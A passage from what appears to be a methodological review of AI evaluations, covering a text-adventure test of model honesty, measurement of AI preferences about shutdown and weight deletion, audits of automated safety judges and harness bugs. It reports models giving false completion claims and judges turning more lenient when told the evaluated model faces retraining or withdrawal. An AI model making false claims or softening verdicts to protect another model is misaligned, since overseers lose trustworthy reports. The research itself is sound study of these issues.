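| Narrator's voice | Plain: 9 firm claims in 60 games | Stylised: 55 firm claims in 180 games |

The three-verdict version added "incomplete", which let the player stop without claiming to know the answer, and 28 of its 40 games ended with that verdict. The two-verdict version gave the model no way to express doubt, so an evaluator who saw only those games might have concluded that it was very overconfident. But Bronder ran the two versions at different times and also changed the translator's instructions, so the new verdict may not explain the whole difference.

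The experiment added one sentence explaining that the player must use a token at the target site to win, and that declaring the quest complete does not complete it. With this sentence, the model tried to use a token in 42 of 58 games, compared with 4 of 59 without it. It also ended fewer games with a verdict, 10 instead of 43, so it had fewer chances to give a false one. False verdicts fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10. Ten games are still compatible with a false-verdict rate as high as 31%, but the change in play suggests that the model had partly misunderstood the rules. If it thought that declaring victory was how to win, its false verdicts are not good evidence of dishonesty.

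The effects of the budget display and the narrator's voice are less certain, because Bronder noticed both only after seeing the data. The number display produced more firm claims than the lantern on eight of the 12 maps and fewer on one, which gives a p-value of 0.04 by the same coin-toss calculation as McNemar's exact test. Stylised narration produced more firm claims than plain narration on ten maps and fewer on none, which gives a p-value of 0.002. But the stylised versions also added a block of instructions to the narrator's prompt, and the extra text may have mattered more than the style. Bronder had wrongly predicted that a heroic voice would produce the most firm claims, followed by plain narration. Bronder treats both effects as hypotheses for a later experiment.

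The translator sometimes recorded a verdict that the player had not given. In one game the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", and the translator recorded a declaration that the quest was complete. Bronder found 8 such games among the 256 that ended with a verdict, and another 3 that were unclear. Leaving them out makes the effects of the display and the voice somewhat smaller but does not reverse either.

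These results come from one model in one invented world, and Bronder doesn't expect effects of the same size elsewhere. But they show how easily changing the game can change how honest the same model appears.

### Five ways of measuring a preference

Researchers who study the possible welfare of AI systems try to measure what models prefer, and their results conflict. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) reported coherent preferences in large models, while Mikaelson and colleagues (2025) found them in only about 10% of the combinations they tested. The two groups used different models, outcomes and questions, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

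Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes fixed. Eight models responded to the same 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or keeping memories between conversations. Each outcome went through five instruments, five times each:

- The model chooses between two described situations.
- The model collects points until an attached cost, graded in numbers, becomes too high.
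- The model does the same with the cost graded in words.
- The model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
- The model predicts which of two situations it would choose.

Hung converted the scores to a common scale and divided their variance into components. Two of these describe how one model's preferences differ from another's. The model-by-outcome component, 0.0279, covers differences that stay the same whichever instrument is used. The model-by-instrument-by-outcome component, 0.1963, covers differences that change with the instrument. The instrument's share of the model-specific signal is therefore

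0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 87.6%

This percentage means little without a comparison, because it would be above zero even if the instruments had no effect. Each instrument measures preferences imperfectly, and some are coarser than others. If a model slightly prefers one outcome to another, for example, a five-level scale may show a tie where repeated pairwise choices show a preference. The calculation counts such mismatches as disagreement between instruments, although the underlying preference is the same.

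To measure this effect, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one fixed set of preferences determined each model's answers on all five instruments. In these simulations, the instrument's share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. The measured share of 87.6% is far more than imprecision alone would produce. Comparing it with zero would still overstate the finding, because a share of about 28% would be no evidence of an instrument effect.

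The share also stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that did not suit the scale in words. All these figures cover only five of the eight models, because Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 3 had too much missing data. Claude refused 18% of the questions, and its usable answers to the trading question were always zero.

Similar tasks gave similar results. Choosing between situations and predicting that choice produced outcome rankings with a correlation of 0.99, and the two point-collecting tasks had a correlation of 0.86. The correlations between the direct choice and the point-collecting tasks were 0.01 with costs in numbers and −0.29 with costs in words. The negative value could be a mistake, because Hung had to write part of the scale in words and may have reversed its direction, but that wouldn't affect the correlation of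 0.01.

Asking the same questions more often would help little. With five instruments and five repeats, the generalizability coefficient for a model's ranking of the outcomes is 0.35. Ten repeats would raise it to 0.38, while ten instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments. This estimate assumes the new instruments differ from one another as much as these five do, so near-copies would not count.

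Some preferences were much easier to measure than others. The coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight but zero for four outcomes, including having one's weights deleted, losing memory between conversations and being able to leave a distressing conversation. These failures matter because Anthropic has already made commitments about preserving the weights of retired models and interviewing them about their preferences.

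### Whether the formats measure different behaviours

These results could all be correct without any of the instruments having made an error, because choosing an answer from a list is a different task from writing one. A person may recognise the capital of Australia among four cities without being able to recall it, and the lower open-ended scores on MMLU fit that pattern. The multiple-choice sycophancy questions list the agreeable answer, while in the open-ended version the model has to produce it. Opus may really resist sycophancy 42% of the time in one format and 75% in the other. Gringras accepts that the two formats draw out related but distinct behaviour.

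This is a good objection, but it limits what an evaluator can claim. If both scores are right, neither measures sycophancy in general, and "GPT-5.2 is less sycophantic than Opus" is true only when the models choose from a list. The open-ended result, if the judge scored it accurately, is probably more relevant to ordinary users, who rarely ask a model to pick from a list of opinions.

The objection also does not cover every case. If a player writes that it is not stopping and the software records that it stopped, the player has not shown a different behaviour. The objection also raises a problem for research on preferences, because a preference is supposed to show up in more than one kind of question. If choosing between situations and giving up points measure unrelated things, it is unclear why either should count as what the model prefers. The instruments may be poor, or the models may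 have no stable preferences. Hung's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Experiments that hold the model fixed can show that a score depends on the question format, but deciding which format is right requires an outside standard. The text adventure comes closest to having one, because the game software can check whether each claim is true. It is still hard to say which version of the game measures the model's honesty more fairly, because with two verdicts the model cannot express doubt, while with three it can always choose "incomplete", which the game never counts as false.

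## Experiments and audits on automated safety judges

Unlike the claims in Bronder's text adventure, most replies to safety prompts cannot be checked against a record, so evaluators usually use an automated judge to score them. Researchers have tested these judges by changing things that should not affect a verdict and by comparing verdicts with human labels.

### From a rubric to a verdict

A judge receives the prompt, the model's reply and usually a rubric that describes what counts as harmful. VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, has an unusually detailed rubric. Its 30-item form, described in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), covers five aspects of a conversation, such as whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it directed the user to human help. The most serious fault determines the rating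 for each aspect, even if the chatbot gave good advice elsewhere.

Other judges return a numerical score, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of several judges, selected its material with the judge StrongREJECT, which rates harmfulness from 0 to 1, and counted scores above 0.5 as harmful. A lower threshold would catch more harmful replies but also flag more harmless ones.

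The software also needs a rule for missing verdicts. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which tests models that answer from retrieved documents, the judge returned no label for 5% of 6,920 replies, and the researchers counted these replies as not matching the harmful reference answer. This is harmless if verdicts are missing at random. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, reports that one judge's safety filter blocked verdicts mostly on replies that violated the standard, in which case counting missing verdicts as safe would help the worst model most.

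### Why error rates differ between models

Judges make most of their mistakes on borderline replies. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared different instructions for judges on a task with known labels. Accuracy was 94% to 98% on a subset called "nearly agree" and 62% to 66% on one called "ambiguous". With the simplest instructions, 359 of the 406 errors were on ambiguous items. Judges will therefore be wrong more often about a model that hedges, giving partial help surrounded by warnings, than about one that either refuses flatly or complies fully.

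The length and style of replies also affect ratings. During practice ratings for VERA-MH, even the clinicians were less consistent when rating chatbots that gave longer, more multifaceted replies. Judges also differ in which kind of error they make more often. In *UDHRBench*, three judges missed violations more often than they wrongly flagged acceptable replies, and a fourth did the opposite.

A judge's published accuracy is also measured on replies from particular models, and a new model may write differently. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one agent do not, in general, apply to another. It proposes a procedure to avoid this problem but does not test it with live judges.

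### Changes that have nothing to do with safety

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges, most of them released in 2024, on 2,303 pairs of replies to safety-related prompts. Each judge had to pick the safer reply or declare a tie. The researchers varied five superficial features: an apologetic opening, a made-up source, a friendly closing offer, a longer paraphrase and the order of the two replies.

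One test paired each reply with a copy of itself that had one of these features added, so the correct verdict was always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo nevertheless favoured the apologetic copy by a net 97%, according to the results table (the abstract gives 98%). Eight other judges also favoured the apologetic copy, by 39% to 83%.

This test exaggerates the practical problem, because the judge has almost nothing else to base its choice on. The second, more realistic test paired replies from two models, added the feature to every reply from one of them and measured the change in that model's win rate. The table shows six of the 11 judges. Positive numbers mean the judge favoured the apology or the reply it read first.

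| Judge | Agreement with people | Apology, near-identical pairs | Apology, real pairs | Order, real pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R Plus | 62% | −2 | +1 | +13 |
| Command R | 62% | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71% | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66% | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | +83 | +13 | −15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67% | +97 | +15 | −4 |

Adding an apology shifted the win rate by at most 15 points, while changing the order of the replies shifted it by up to 29. Evaluators can easily correct for order by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Apologies are harder to correct for because real models differ in how often they apologise. In the test, one model apologised in every reply. If the effect is proportional to the apology rate, a model whose rate is 20 percentage points higher than its rival's would gain about 3 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the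 judge, which is as large as many of the differences evaluators care about.

Agreement with people, the first column of the table, is a poor guide to the other columns. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often but reacted strongly to apologies. No judge agreed with people less often than Command R Plus, which hardly reacted to apologies. A judge can score well on a validation set by detecting apologies if most of the safe replies in the set contain one.

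Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decided by majority vote. The best jury had three members, two of them chosen partly because they favoured opposite positions. It was much less sensitive than most single judges, although apology and order still affected it. Its advantage may be somewhat overstated, because they apparently chose its members using the same data they tested it on.

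### An audit with 6,642 human labels

*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four specialised safety judges with human labels. The researchers put 100 requests from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to four open models. They used five kinds of prompting, from asking directly to automated attacks that make thousands of attempts. People rated 6,642 of the replies from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and replies rated 3 or more counted as harmful.

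For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the sample so that half the replies for each combination of model and attack were harmful, which means guessing would be right 50% of the time. On direct requests, HarmBench's own classifier was right on 45% of the replies from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. With balanced data, the factor Se + Sp − 1 from the misclassification formula equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it would be −0.10 for Llama, which reverses true differences, and 0.16 for Gemma, which shrinks them to about a sixth.

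This 13-point gap is weak evidence by itself. It is only about two standard errors, since the balanced sample has about 137 replies per combination, and the audit picked the example from 80 combinations of judge, model and attack. The low overall accuracy is much better supported. Changing the threshold did not help. On Llama's replies, one judge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

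However, these figures apply only to difficult replies. To save money, the researchers had people review only the replies that StrongREJECT had flagged, which left out nearly all the plain refusals. Suppose a judge scores 900 plain refusals correctly and gets 55 of 100 difficult replies right. Its accuracy is 95.5% on the whole set and 55% on the difficult replies. High agreement in validation studies and near-chance accuracy in this audit can therefore both be correct.

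The contested replies still matter, because they supply most of the recorded successes. By the audit's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies as harmful, or 22%. (The text calls the 1,437 harmful replies 78% of the total, which must be a slip. It also reports that ratings become less common from 1 to 5, so ratings of 3 or more cannot make up 78%.)

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false flags. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, an attack that draws 1,000 harmless replies has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The audit corrected for this by multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. In one worked case, the attack with the highest recorded success rate had the lowest after this correction.

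This correction is rough. If an attack produces five flagged replies to the same request and each independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%, so multiplying by 30% would greatly underestimate the attack's chance of success. The audit also has no data on harmful replies that StrongREJECT missed. It reordered attacks in an example and did not recalculate any published leaderboard. Still, a published ranking deserves little trust if it counts one flagged reply as a success and allows some attacks many more attempts than others.

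### Identical answers in a different context

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge's instructions. They collected 1,520 answers of four kinds: good answers, subtly harmful ones, openly harmful ones and refusals. Three judges, two from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, scored every answer with neutral instructions, then again with a note about what the results would mean for the model under evaluation: retraining, withdrawal from service or wider release.

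The notes mostly made the judges more lenient. In the largest shift in the main results, the share of subtly harmful answers to HarmBench requests that DeepSeek-R1 labeled unsafe fell from 33.1% to 23.3%. The shifts averaged between 2.2 and 3.5 percentage points across answer types and two safety benchmarks.

To test the overall direction, Gupta and colleagues divided the results into 72 cells, one for each combination of judge, note, answer type and safety benchmark. They report that 58 cells showed leniency or no change. If each cell were a fair coin toss, the probability of a result that lopsided would be far below 0.001.

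The full tables show 46 lenient cells, 10 unchanged and 16 stricter, so the total for lenient and unchanged cells is 56 rather than 58. Counting the unchanged cells as lenient also favours the hypothesis. Without them, the split is 46 to 16, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.0001.

A more serious problem is that the cells are not independent. All three notes share one neutral baseline, so a baseline that was high by chance would make all three look lenient. Averaging the three shifts for each baseline leaves 24 results, of which 17 are lenient, 5 are stricter and 2 are zero, with a one-sided p-value of 0.008. The finding still holds, but it depends mostly on HarmBench, where 11 results are lenient and none are stricter. On WildGuard, the other benchmark, 6 are lenient and 5 are stricter.

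Gupta and colleagues also applied McNemar's test to the individual answers in five cells and found all five shifts significant. They describe these as the cells with the largest shifts, but all five shifts are towards leniency. The tables contain larger shifts towards strictness, including one of 11.3 points for refusals on MT-Bench, a set of general questions.

One of the p-values also looks too small. The number of answers DeepSeek-V3 labeled unsafe fell from 59 of 80 to 49, with a reported p-value below 0.001. Even if only ten verdicts changed, all in the same direction, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.002.

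These tests can detect a fault in the instrument because only the instrument changed. But they do not show which part of the note caused the shift. The tests included no control note of similar length on an irrelevant topic, and all three notes had similar average effects, even though Gupta and colleagues expected the one about wider release to make judges stricter. Perhaps any extra text about an evaluation would cause a similar shift.

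Gupta and colleagues also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had taken the notes into account and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so a count of zero may mean that the search failed.

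The leniency could also distort a comparison of models, because it varied with the kind of answer. On HarmBench the shift averaged about 6 points for subtly harmful answers and much less for the other kinds. If 40% of one model's answers and 10% of another's were subtly harmful, the note would lower their recorded unsafe rates by about 2.4 and 0.6 points, creating a gap of 1.8 points.

### Juries of several judges

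A jury reduces errors most when its members make different mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far this holds. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the jury carries roughly as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. They tested open models and recent frontier models on 300 pairs of replies from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

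| Jury | Average accuracy of members | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 65% | 2.3 | 69% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 1.8 | 65% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 1.4 | 68% |
| All eleven | 67% | 3.1 | 71% |

The three frontier judges from different companies were the most accurate individually, but their errors had a correlation of 0.60. When two of them make the same mistake, they outvote the third, so a majority can do worse than its average member. With 300 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of almost 3 points, so the ranking of the juries is uncertain, though the overlap in errors is much clearer.

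Shared errors also invalidate a significance test that counts every vote as a separate observation. In one example with ten judges and 100 pairs, Hossain and colleagues got a z-score of 2.03 when they counted 1,000 votes and 1.52 when they counted 100 pairs. If the ratio between those scores is typical, a test designed to have a 5% false alarm rate would have a rate of about 14%. In up to 28% of their comparisons, the result was significant only when they counted votes.

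Unanimous agreement among judges is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of these errors are defensible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges of harmful replies were also sometimes wrong when they agreed almost unanimously.

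Juries sometimes outperform single judges. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), six judges together scored 0.85 on a measure of how well they told faulty records of clinical actions from sound ones, compared with 0.81 for the best single judge. But in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge. That comparison slightly favors the single judge, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results.

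### When judges agree with people

Automated judges make it possible to run evaluations that are too large for people to score in full. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, people checked 100 replies and a judge scored 6,920. Bentley and colleagues needed 270 clinician readings to get three opinions on each of 90 conversations, some thousands of words long. A developer would need a standing team of clinicians to repeat that for every new version.

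Judges are also usually consistent across runs. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of four judges five times, agreement ranged from 0.92 to 0.98 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. In *Safer or Luckier?*, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes on a second run, but the changes nearly cancelled out and moved win rates by 0.5 points.

Automated judges agree with people most when they have something definite to look for. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* had a reference answer for each question and agreed with two human raters on 95% and 96% of replies, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (97%). In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), a study of conversations with distressed or deluded users, three judges' agreement with people ranged from 0.74 to 0.86 on safety criteria but only from 0.17 to 0.57 on empathy.

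Automated judges can't be expected to agree perfectly with people, because people disagree with each other. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for safety tests, reports a kappa of 0.61 between the judge and people on whether a model had fully complied with a request, compared with 0.56 between two people. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), a judge and a person gave the same severity rating on 80 samples at least as often as two people did.

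Newer judges also do well on some broader tasks. In *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict in 269 of 300 cases. But the researchers inspected disagreements one by one. If they looked less closely at cases where the judge agreed with the first human verdict, some shared mistakes will have counted as agreement.

The VERA-MH study is probably the best evidence for safety judges, though it comes from Spring Health, which develops the test. Agreement among clinicians was 0.77, and agreement between the main judge, GPT-4o, and the clinicians' majority view was 0.81. The second figure benefits from using a majority view, which is less noisy than one person's. When the judge is added as one more rater, agreement is 0.76, so it performed about as well as another clinician.

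Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the clinicians' majority view (0.82) but caught only 77% of the ratings they considered potentially very harmful. GPT-5.2 caught 85% despite its lower agreement (0.78).

False alarms make up a larger share of a judge's warnings when faults are rarer. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* estimates that 63% of its best judge's warnings would be correct if 5% of cases contained a fault, but only 25% would be if 1% did.

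Agreement in the VERA-MH study also depended on the chatbot. It was 0.92 for conversations with GPT-4o and 0.71 with Gemini 3, and the 95% intervals do not overlap even though each figure comes from only 30 conversations. GPT-4o was judging its own conversations in the first case, but the other judges showed a similar pattern. The clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o, so its conversations may have been easier to rate. An evaluator using this judge to compare the two chatbots would still have noticeably less accurate scores for Gemini 3.

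## Significant results that were traced to the instrument

Evaluators can avoid a judge's errors by scoring replies with a mechanical test, where one is possible. Otterson (2026) did this in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, which compared two AI models that write tests for software. The comparison still produced a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, but the difference nearly disappeared after Otterson repaired a fault in the harness.

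### A token limit on one of two models

The experiment measured how well the models' tests catch bugs. Software planted small bugs in five Python modules, one at a time, and a bug counted as caught if a test passed on the original code and failed on the altered code. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, wrote a first set of tests for each module. A critic model then received a list of the bugs those tests had missed and wrote more tests to catch them, for up to four rounds. The critic was Sonnet itself in one version and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in the other. Before the paid runs, Otterson committed to the hypothesis that Terra would catch more bugs as the critic than Sonnet would.

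The first analysis seemed to confirm this. The version with Terra caught 217 bugs that the version with Sonnet missed (b = 217), and the reverse never happened (c = 0). The p-value above is the chance that 217 fair coin tosses all land the same way, 2/2²¹⁷.

But the harness had capped Sonnet's replies at 16,000 tokens and set no cap for Terra. Sonnet is much wordier than Terra, and in a later experiment it produced 6.7 times as many tokens as critic. When one of Sonnet's replies hit the cap, the harness received an incomplete test file, rejected it and gave Sonnet no credit for that round. Otterson raised the cap, added a check for cut-off replies and reran the affected cases where possible. That left b = 5 and c = 0, with p = 0.0625.

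| Module | Bugs in the comparison | Caught only with Terra, first analysis | Caught only with Terra, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| attrition-risk-ml | 255 | 185 | No valid result |
| packaging | 69 | 32 | 0 |
| graph-guard | 22 | 0 | 5 |
| idna | 187 | 0 | 0 |
| rag-guard | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 558 | 217 | 5 |

The best evidence that the cap was to blame comes from the packaging module. Both of Sonnet's original rounds as critic had ended at exactly 16,000 tokens. With the higher cap, Sonnet's version caught 68 of the 69 bugs, the same 68 as Terra's. But this was a single rerun, and Sonnet also wrote new initial tests for it, so luck may have contributed to the improvement. When Otterson later had Sonnet write initial tests for this module five times, each set caught between 29 and 45 bugs.

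The evidence is weaker for the attrition-risk-ml module, which supplied 185 of the 217 pairs (85%). Sonnet's original run had hit the cap there as well, so it was not a fair test. But all four reruns failed because of an unrelated software deadlock, and Otterson recorded the result as missing, under a rule written before the last attempt. Nobody knows how many of the 185 pairs would have remained in a fair comparison. The initial tests also varied widely, catching from 50 to 168 bugs before the critic had done anything, across five attempts that were apparently on this module.

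The five pairs on graph-guard must be new disagreements that appeared in the reruns, because the other two modules already account for all 217. Otterson is therefore wrong to describe the five as what remains of the original effect.

The corrected result is also poor evidence that the critics are equally good, because an exact McNemar test can't reach significance with only five discordant pairs. On the other three modules, both critics caught every bug or all but one, so there was almost no room for a difference.

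The same fault weakened another of Otterson's comparisons, which tested whether Sonnet with a critic's rounds caught more bugs than Sonnet's initial tests alone. The split was 79 to 5 before the repair and 105 to 0 after it, because the cap had been discarding some of the critic's work.

### Why the checks missed it and how it came back

The harness had checks for several other faults, and one of them caught a failure that would have silently recorded every planted bug as unchecked. A cut-off reply caused no crash or error message. The harness logged it as a rejected file, with a reason that seemed unrelated to length, and some rejected files are normal when models write code.

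Otterson had registered the hypothesis, the test and the criterion for success in advance, but this did not help either, because the false result satisfied all three.

A deliberately hostile review of the completed analysis found the fault only after all 15 runs had finished. The reviewer, apparently an AI model from a different developer, asked why these particular rounds had failed. Each version of the experiment had also started from its own set of initial tests, a problem found in a later review of the manuscript. Otterson then ran a second experiment in which both critics started from the same tests, with five repetitions on each of four modules.

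Sonnet hit the new cap of 32,000 tokens three times in that experiment. This time the harness labelled the replies as cut off, but it still gave no credit for them. In one packaging run, Sonnet's first round failed because of a formatting error and its second hit the cap, so it caught none of the 40 remaining bugs while Terra caught 39. That run accounts for 39 of the 66 extra bugs that Terra caught across all 20 repetitions.

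Overall, Terra caught 17.8 percentage points more of the remaining bugs than Sonnet, with an interval of 3.9 to 34.7. Without the packaging run, the difference is 12.9 points. Terra also did better on graph-guard in the three repetitions where the harness accepted all of Sonnet's rounds. Terra may therefore be the better critic on some code, in which case the original result had the right direction but was far off in size.

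The repair does not cover Terra, because the harness can detect a cut-off reply only if it set the cap, and it sets none for that model. If OpenAI's servers cut a reply short, the harness would again record an ordinary failure. Otterson discloses this and reports no sign that it happened.

Otterson is the paper's only author, and an AI assistant drafted the text from the experiment's records. Otterson states that every figure was checked against those records, which are public.

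### Six failures in one study

Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who found that retraining a model with a new random seed could change its score by 7.7 points, also describe six faults in the instruments of their Greek study. Four of these faults produced results that they believed and wrote up but later withdrew.

The largest fault was in the scorer. The prompt asked the model to finish with a line stating its answer, but the scorer searched the whole reply and took the last option mentioned. A model that wrote "The answer is B" and then explained why C was wrong could be scored as choosing C. This penalised models that explained themselves after answering, and on one set of questions it gave the fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points (18 standard errors, p < 10⁻⁷⁰). The advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the scorer to look for the requested line first.

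Taking the last answer is sometimes the right rule. Gringras uses the last valid answer marker, such as "Answer: (A)", because Llama 4 tends to reason at length before giving its final answer. This raised Llama 4's accuracy on BBQ, the social bias benchmark, from 76.7% to 93.0% in one condition. Unlike the Greek scorer, which accepted any mention of an option, Gringras's parser looks for a marker.

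The other five failures, and the control that exposed each, were:

| Fault | Effect on the results | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form answers lowered commonsense scores | All 12 fine-tuned models seemed to have lost ability, by about 3 points | Asking 300 questions again for a letter only, which gave a gain of 1.7 points |
| 175 of 450 logic questions overlapped with the training text | Removing them moved models' scores by 0.7 to 22.2 points | A search for shared 13-word sequences in a source they had assumed was only for testing |
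| The AI model that translated the mathematics problems had also written training examples | Fine-tuned models gained an advantage over the original | A comparison with 250 problems translated by people |
| The scorer misread Greek numbers, in which 17.500 means 17,500 | It marked five correct answers out of 1,100 as wrong | Rereading the scorer's code before using it to train a model |
| A default setting switched off the model's reasoning | Only 1.1% of replies lacked the requested answer line, compared with 24% before | Regenerating a known baseline and rescoring the old replies |

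The commonsense result appeared to have replicated 12 times. If the 12 comparisons were independent, the p-value would be 0.0005. But the researchers had compared all 12 models with the same original model, on the same questions and in the same format, so one fault could affect every comparison. The gain of 1.7 points on 300 questions is too small to show that fine-tuning helped, but it removes most of the reason to believe that fine-tuning hurt. The letter-only format is not better in general, since on the logic questions it lowered the original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

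The translation fault changed which model came first. On the problems translated by people, the original model scored 95.6% and the three fine-tuned models scored between 87.6% and 94.0%. On the machine-translated problems, the original fell to 90.7%, while two of the fine-tuned models scored about 95%. Kirouane and Petrocheilos think the fine-tuned models had learned the machine translator's style of Greek. That is plausible, because if the machine-translated problems were harder, the fine-tuned models should have lost points too. A search for copied questions would not have found this fault, because the problems themselves were new.

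They also report a bug outside the list of six. Their software left a stray marker at the start of correct answers from one family of models, and an AI judge failed the answers because of it. After the fix, an apparent loss of fluency in Greek became a gain.

### A pronoun read as an answer

The parser bug behind Gringras's 48-point gap appeared in tests of two commercial kits for building AI agents, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The questions had two options, A and B. When the parser could not find an answer in the expected form, it accepted any standalone capital letter, so it counted replies that began "I can determine that…" as choosing option I. The OpenAI kit's instructions tended to produce replies in full sentences, averaging 765 characters, while CrewAI's replies averaged one character.

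After Gringras restricted the parser to letters that were real options, the gap between the kits' scores fell to 15 points, so the bug had caused about two thirds of the original gap. The paper attributes the remaining 15 points to the format of the replies as well.

Gringras had also run a specification curve, which repeats an analysis under many defensible choices to see whether the result holds. The main curve has 18 versions, which vary the benchmarks, the models and the treatment of unreadable answers, and a larger one has 384. Neither revealed the bug, apparently because both cover only the main study, whose parser already rejected letters that were not options. Even a curve that included the faulty scores would probably not have revealed it, because every version would have used the same misread letters.

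The same tests had another fault. BBQ stores its answer options separately from the question, and the software for the agent kits loaded only the question, so the models never saw the options. As a result, none of the four models ever chose "unknown" with any of the three kits that Gringras tested, which looked like a large increase in bias. Gringras found both faults by reading the exact prompts and replies.

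### A keyword filter that changed four findings

Gringras used 11,622 replies to dangerous and borderline requests to compare an AI judge with a filter that detects refusals by keyword. The two agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35. Using the filter would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

One of DeepSeek's scores on borderline requests, for instance, fell by 14.2 points when measured with the filter but rose by 3.6 when measured with the judge. The filter flagged 39.3% of 407 intermediate replies for leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. The finding that held up with both was that refusals of harmless requests fell under the map-reduce scaffold, by 15.3 points with the filter and 13.7 with the judge.

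An earlier version of the paper did use keyword scoring, although the registered plan called for the AI judge. Gringras later returned to the plan.

The comparison does not prove that the judge was right. A second AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with it on 95% of a sample (kappa 0.86), but GPT-5.2 agreed much less on a smaller sample of these replies (kappa 0.49). Without human labels, the safest conclusion is that these four findings depended on the scorer.

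### What the faults had in common

| Fault | What it penalised | How someone found it | Clue in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otterson's token cap | Long replies from one company's model | Review of the finished analysis | Two replies of exactly 16,000 tokens |
| The Greek scorer | Explanations after the answer | Scoring the requested line | An advantage of 18 standard errors |
| Gringras's parser | Answers in full sentences | Reading replies next to their scores | "I" as the answer to an A-or-B question |
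| Gringras's keyword filter | Long refusals with explanations | Rescoring with an AI judge | Poor agreement between the two scorers |

All four faults did more harm to the scores of models that wrote longer replies, so length is a good first thing to check. An evaluator can list each model's average reply length, the share of its replies that reached the token limit and the share that the parser could not read. If these differ sharply between the models, the difference in scores needs a closer look. This check will not catch every fault. The missing BBQ options affected all the models alike, and the translation fault was unrelated to length.

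The false results also tended to match what the researchers expected. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say this is why theirs went undetected for so long, and Otterson's 217 pairs supported the registered hypothesis. Researchers probably look harder for a fault when a result surprises them. If so, the faults that remain in published work will tend to favour the researchers' hypotheses.

These cases can't show whether such faults affect one significant result in five or one in 500. They include only faults that someone caught and chose to publish, and there is no count of the comparisons that had no faults or had faults nobody noticed. Otterson presents the token cap as the paper's main contribution, and a less dramatic fault might never have led to a paper.

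### Warning signs in a table of scores

Faults that people catch are more likely to have left visible traces, so checking for the signs below will miss many other faults, but it takes little effort.

One sign of a measurement artifact is that every discordant pair favours the same model. Even when one model is clearly better, the other will usually succeed on a few items that the better one misses. But this sign is weaker when one score is nearly perfect. Terra's version missed only one bug in each of the two modules behind the 217 pairs, so at most two pairs could have gone the other way. Otterson's corrected comparison of tests with and without a critic was just as lopsided, at 105 to 0, because the critic only adds tests. In the original result, it was stranger that a capable model had written two rounds of new tests for the packaging module without catching any more bugs.

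The size of a difference can also suggest a measurement artifact if the evaluator knows what size to expect. The Greek scorer's 29.8-point difference was almost four times the range that Kirouane and Petrocheilos found between retrainings of the same model. Gringras's 48-point gap came from questions with two options, so unless the better kit scored at least 98%, the other scored below the 50% expected from guessing.

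A tiny p-value does little to show that a difference between models is real, because a consistent measurement fault can produce one too. Small faults also don't make the results look suspicious. Misreading Greek numbers, for example, changed one score by less than half a point.

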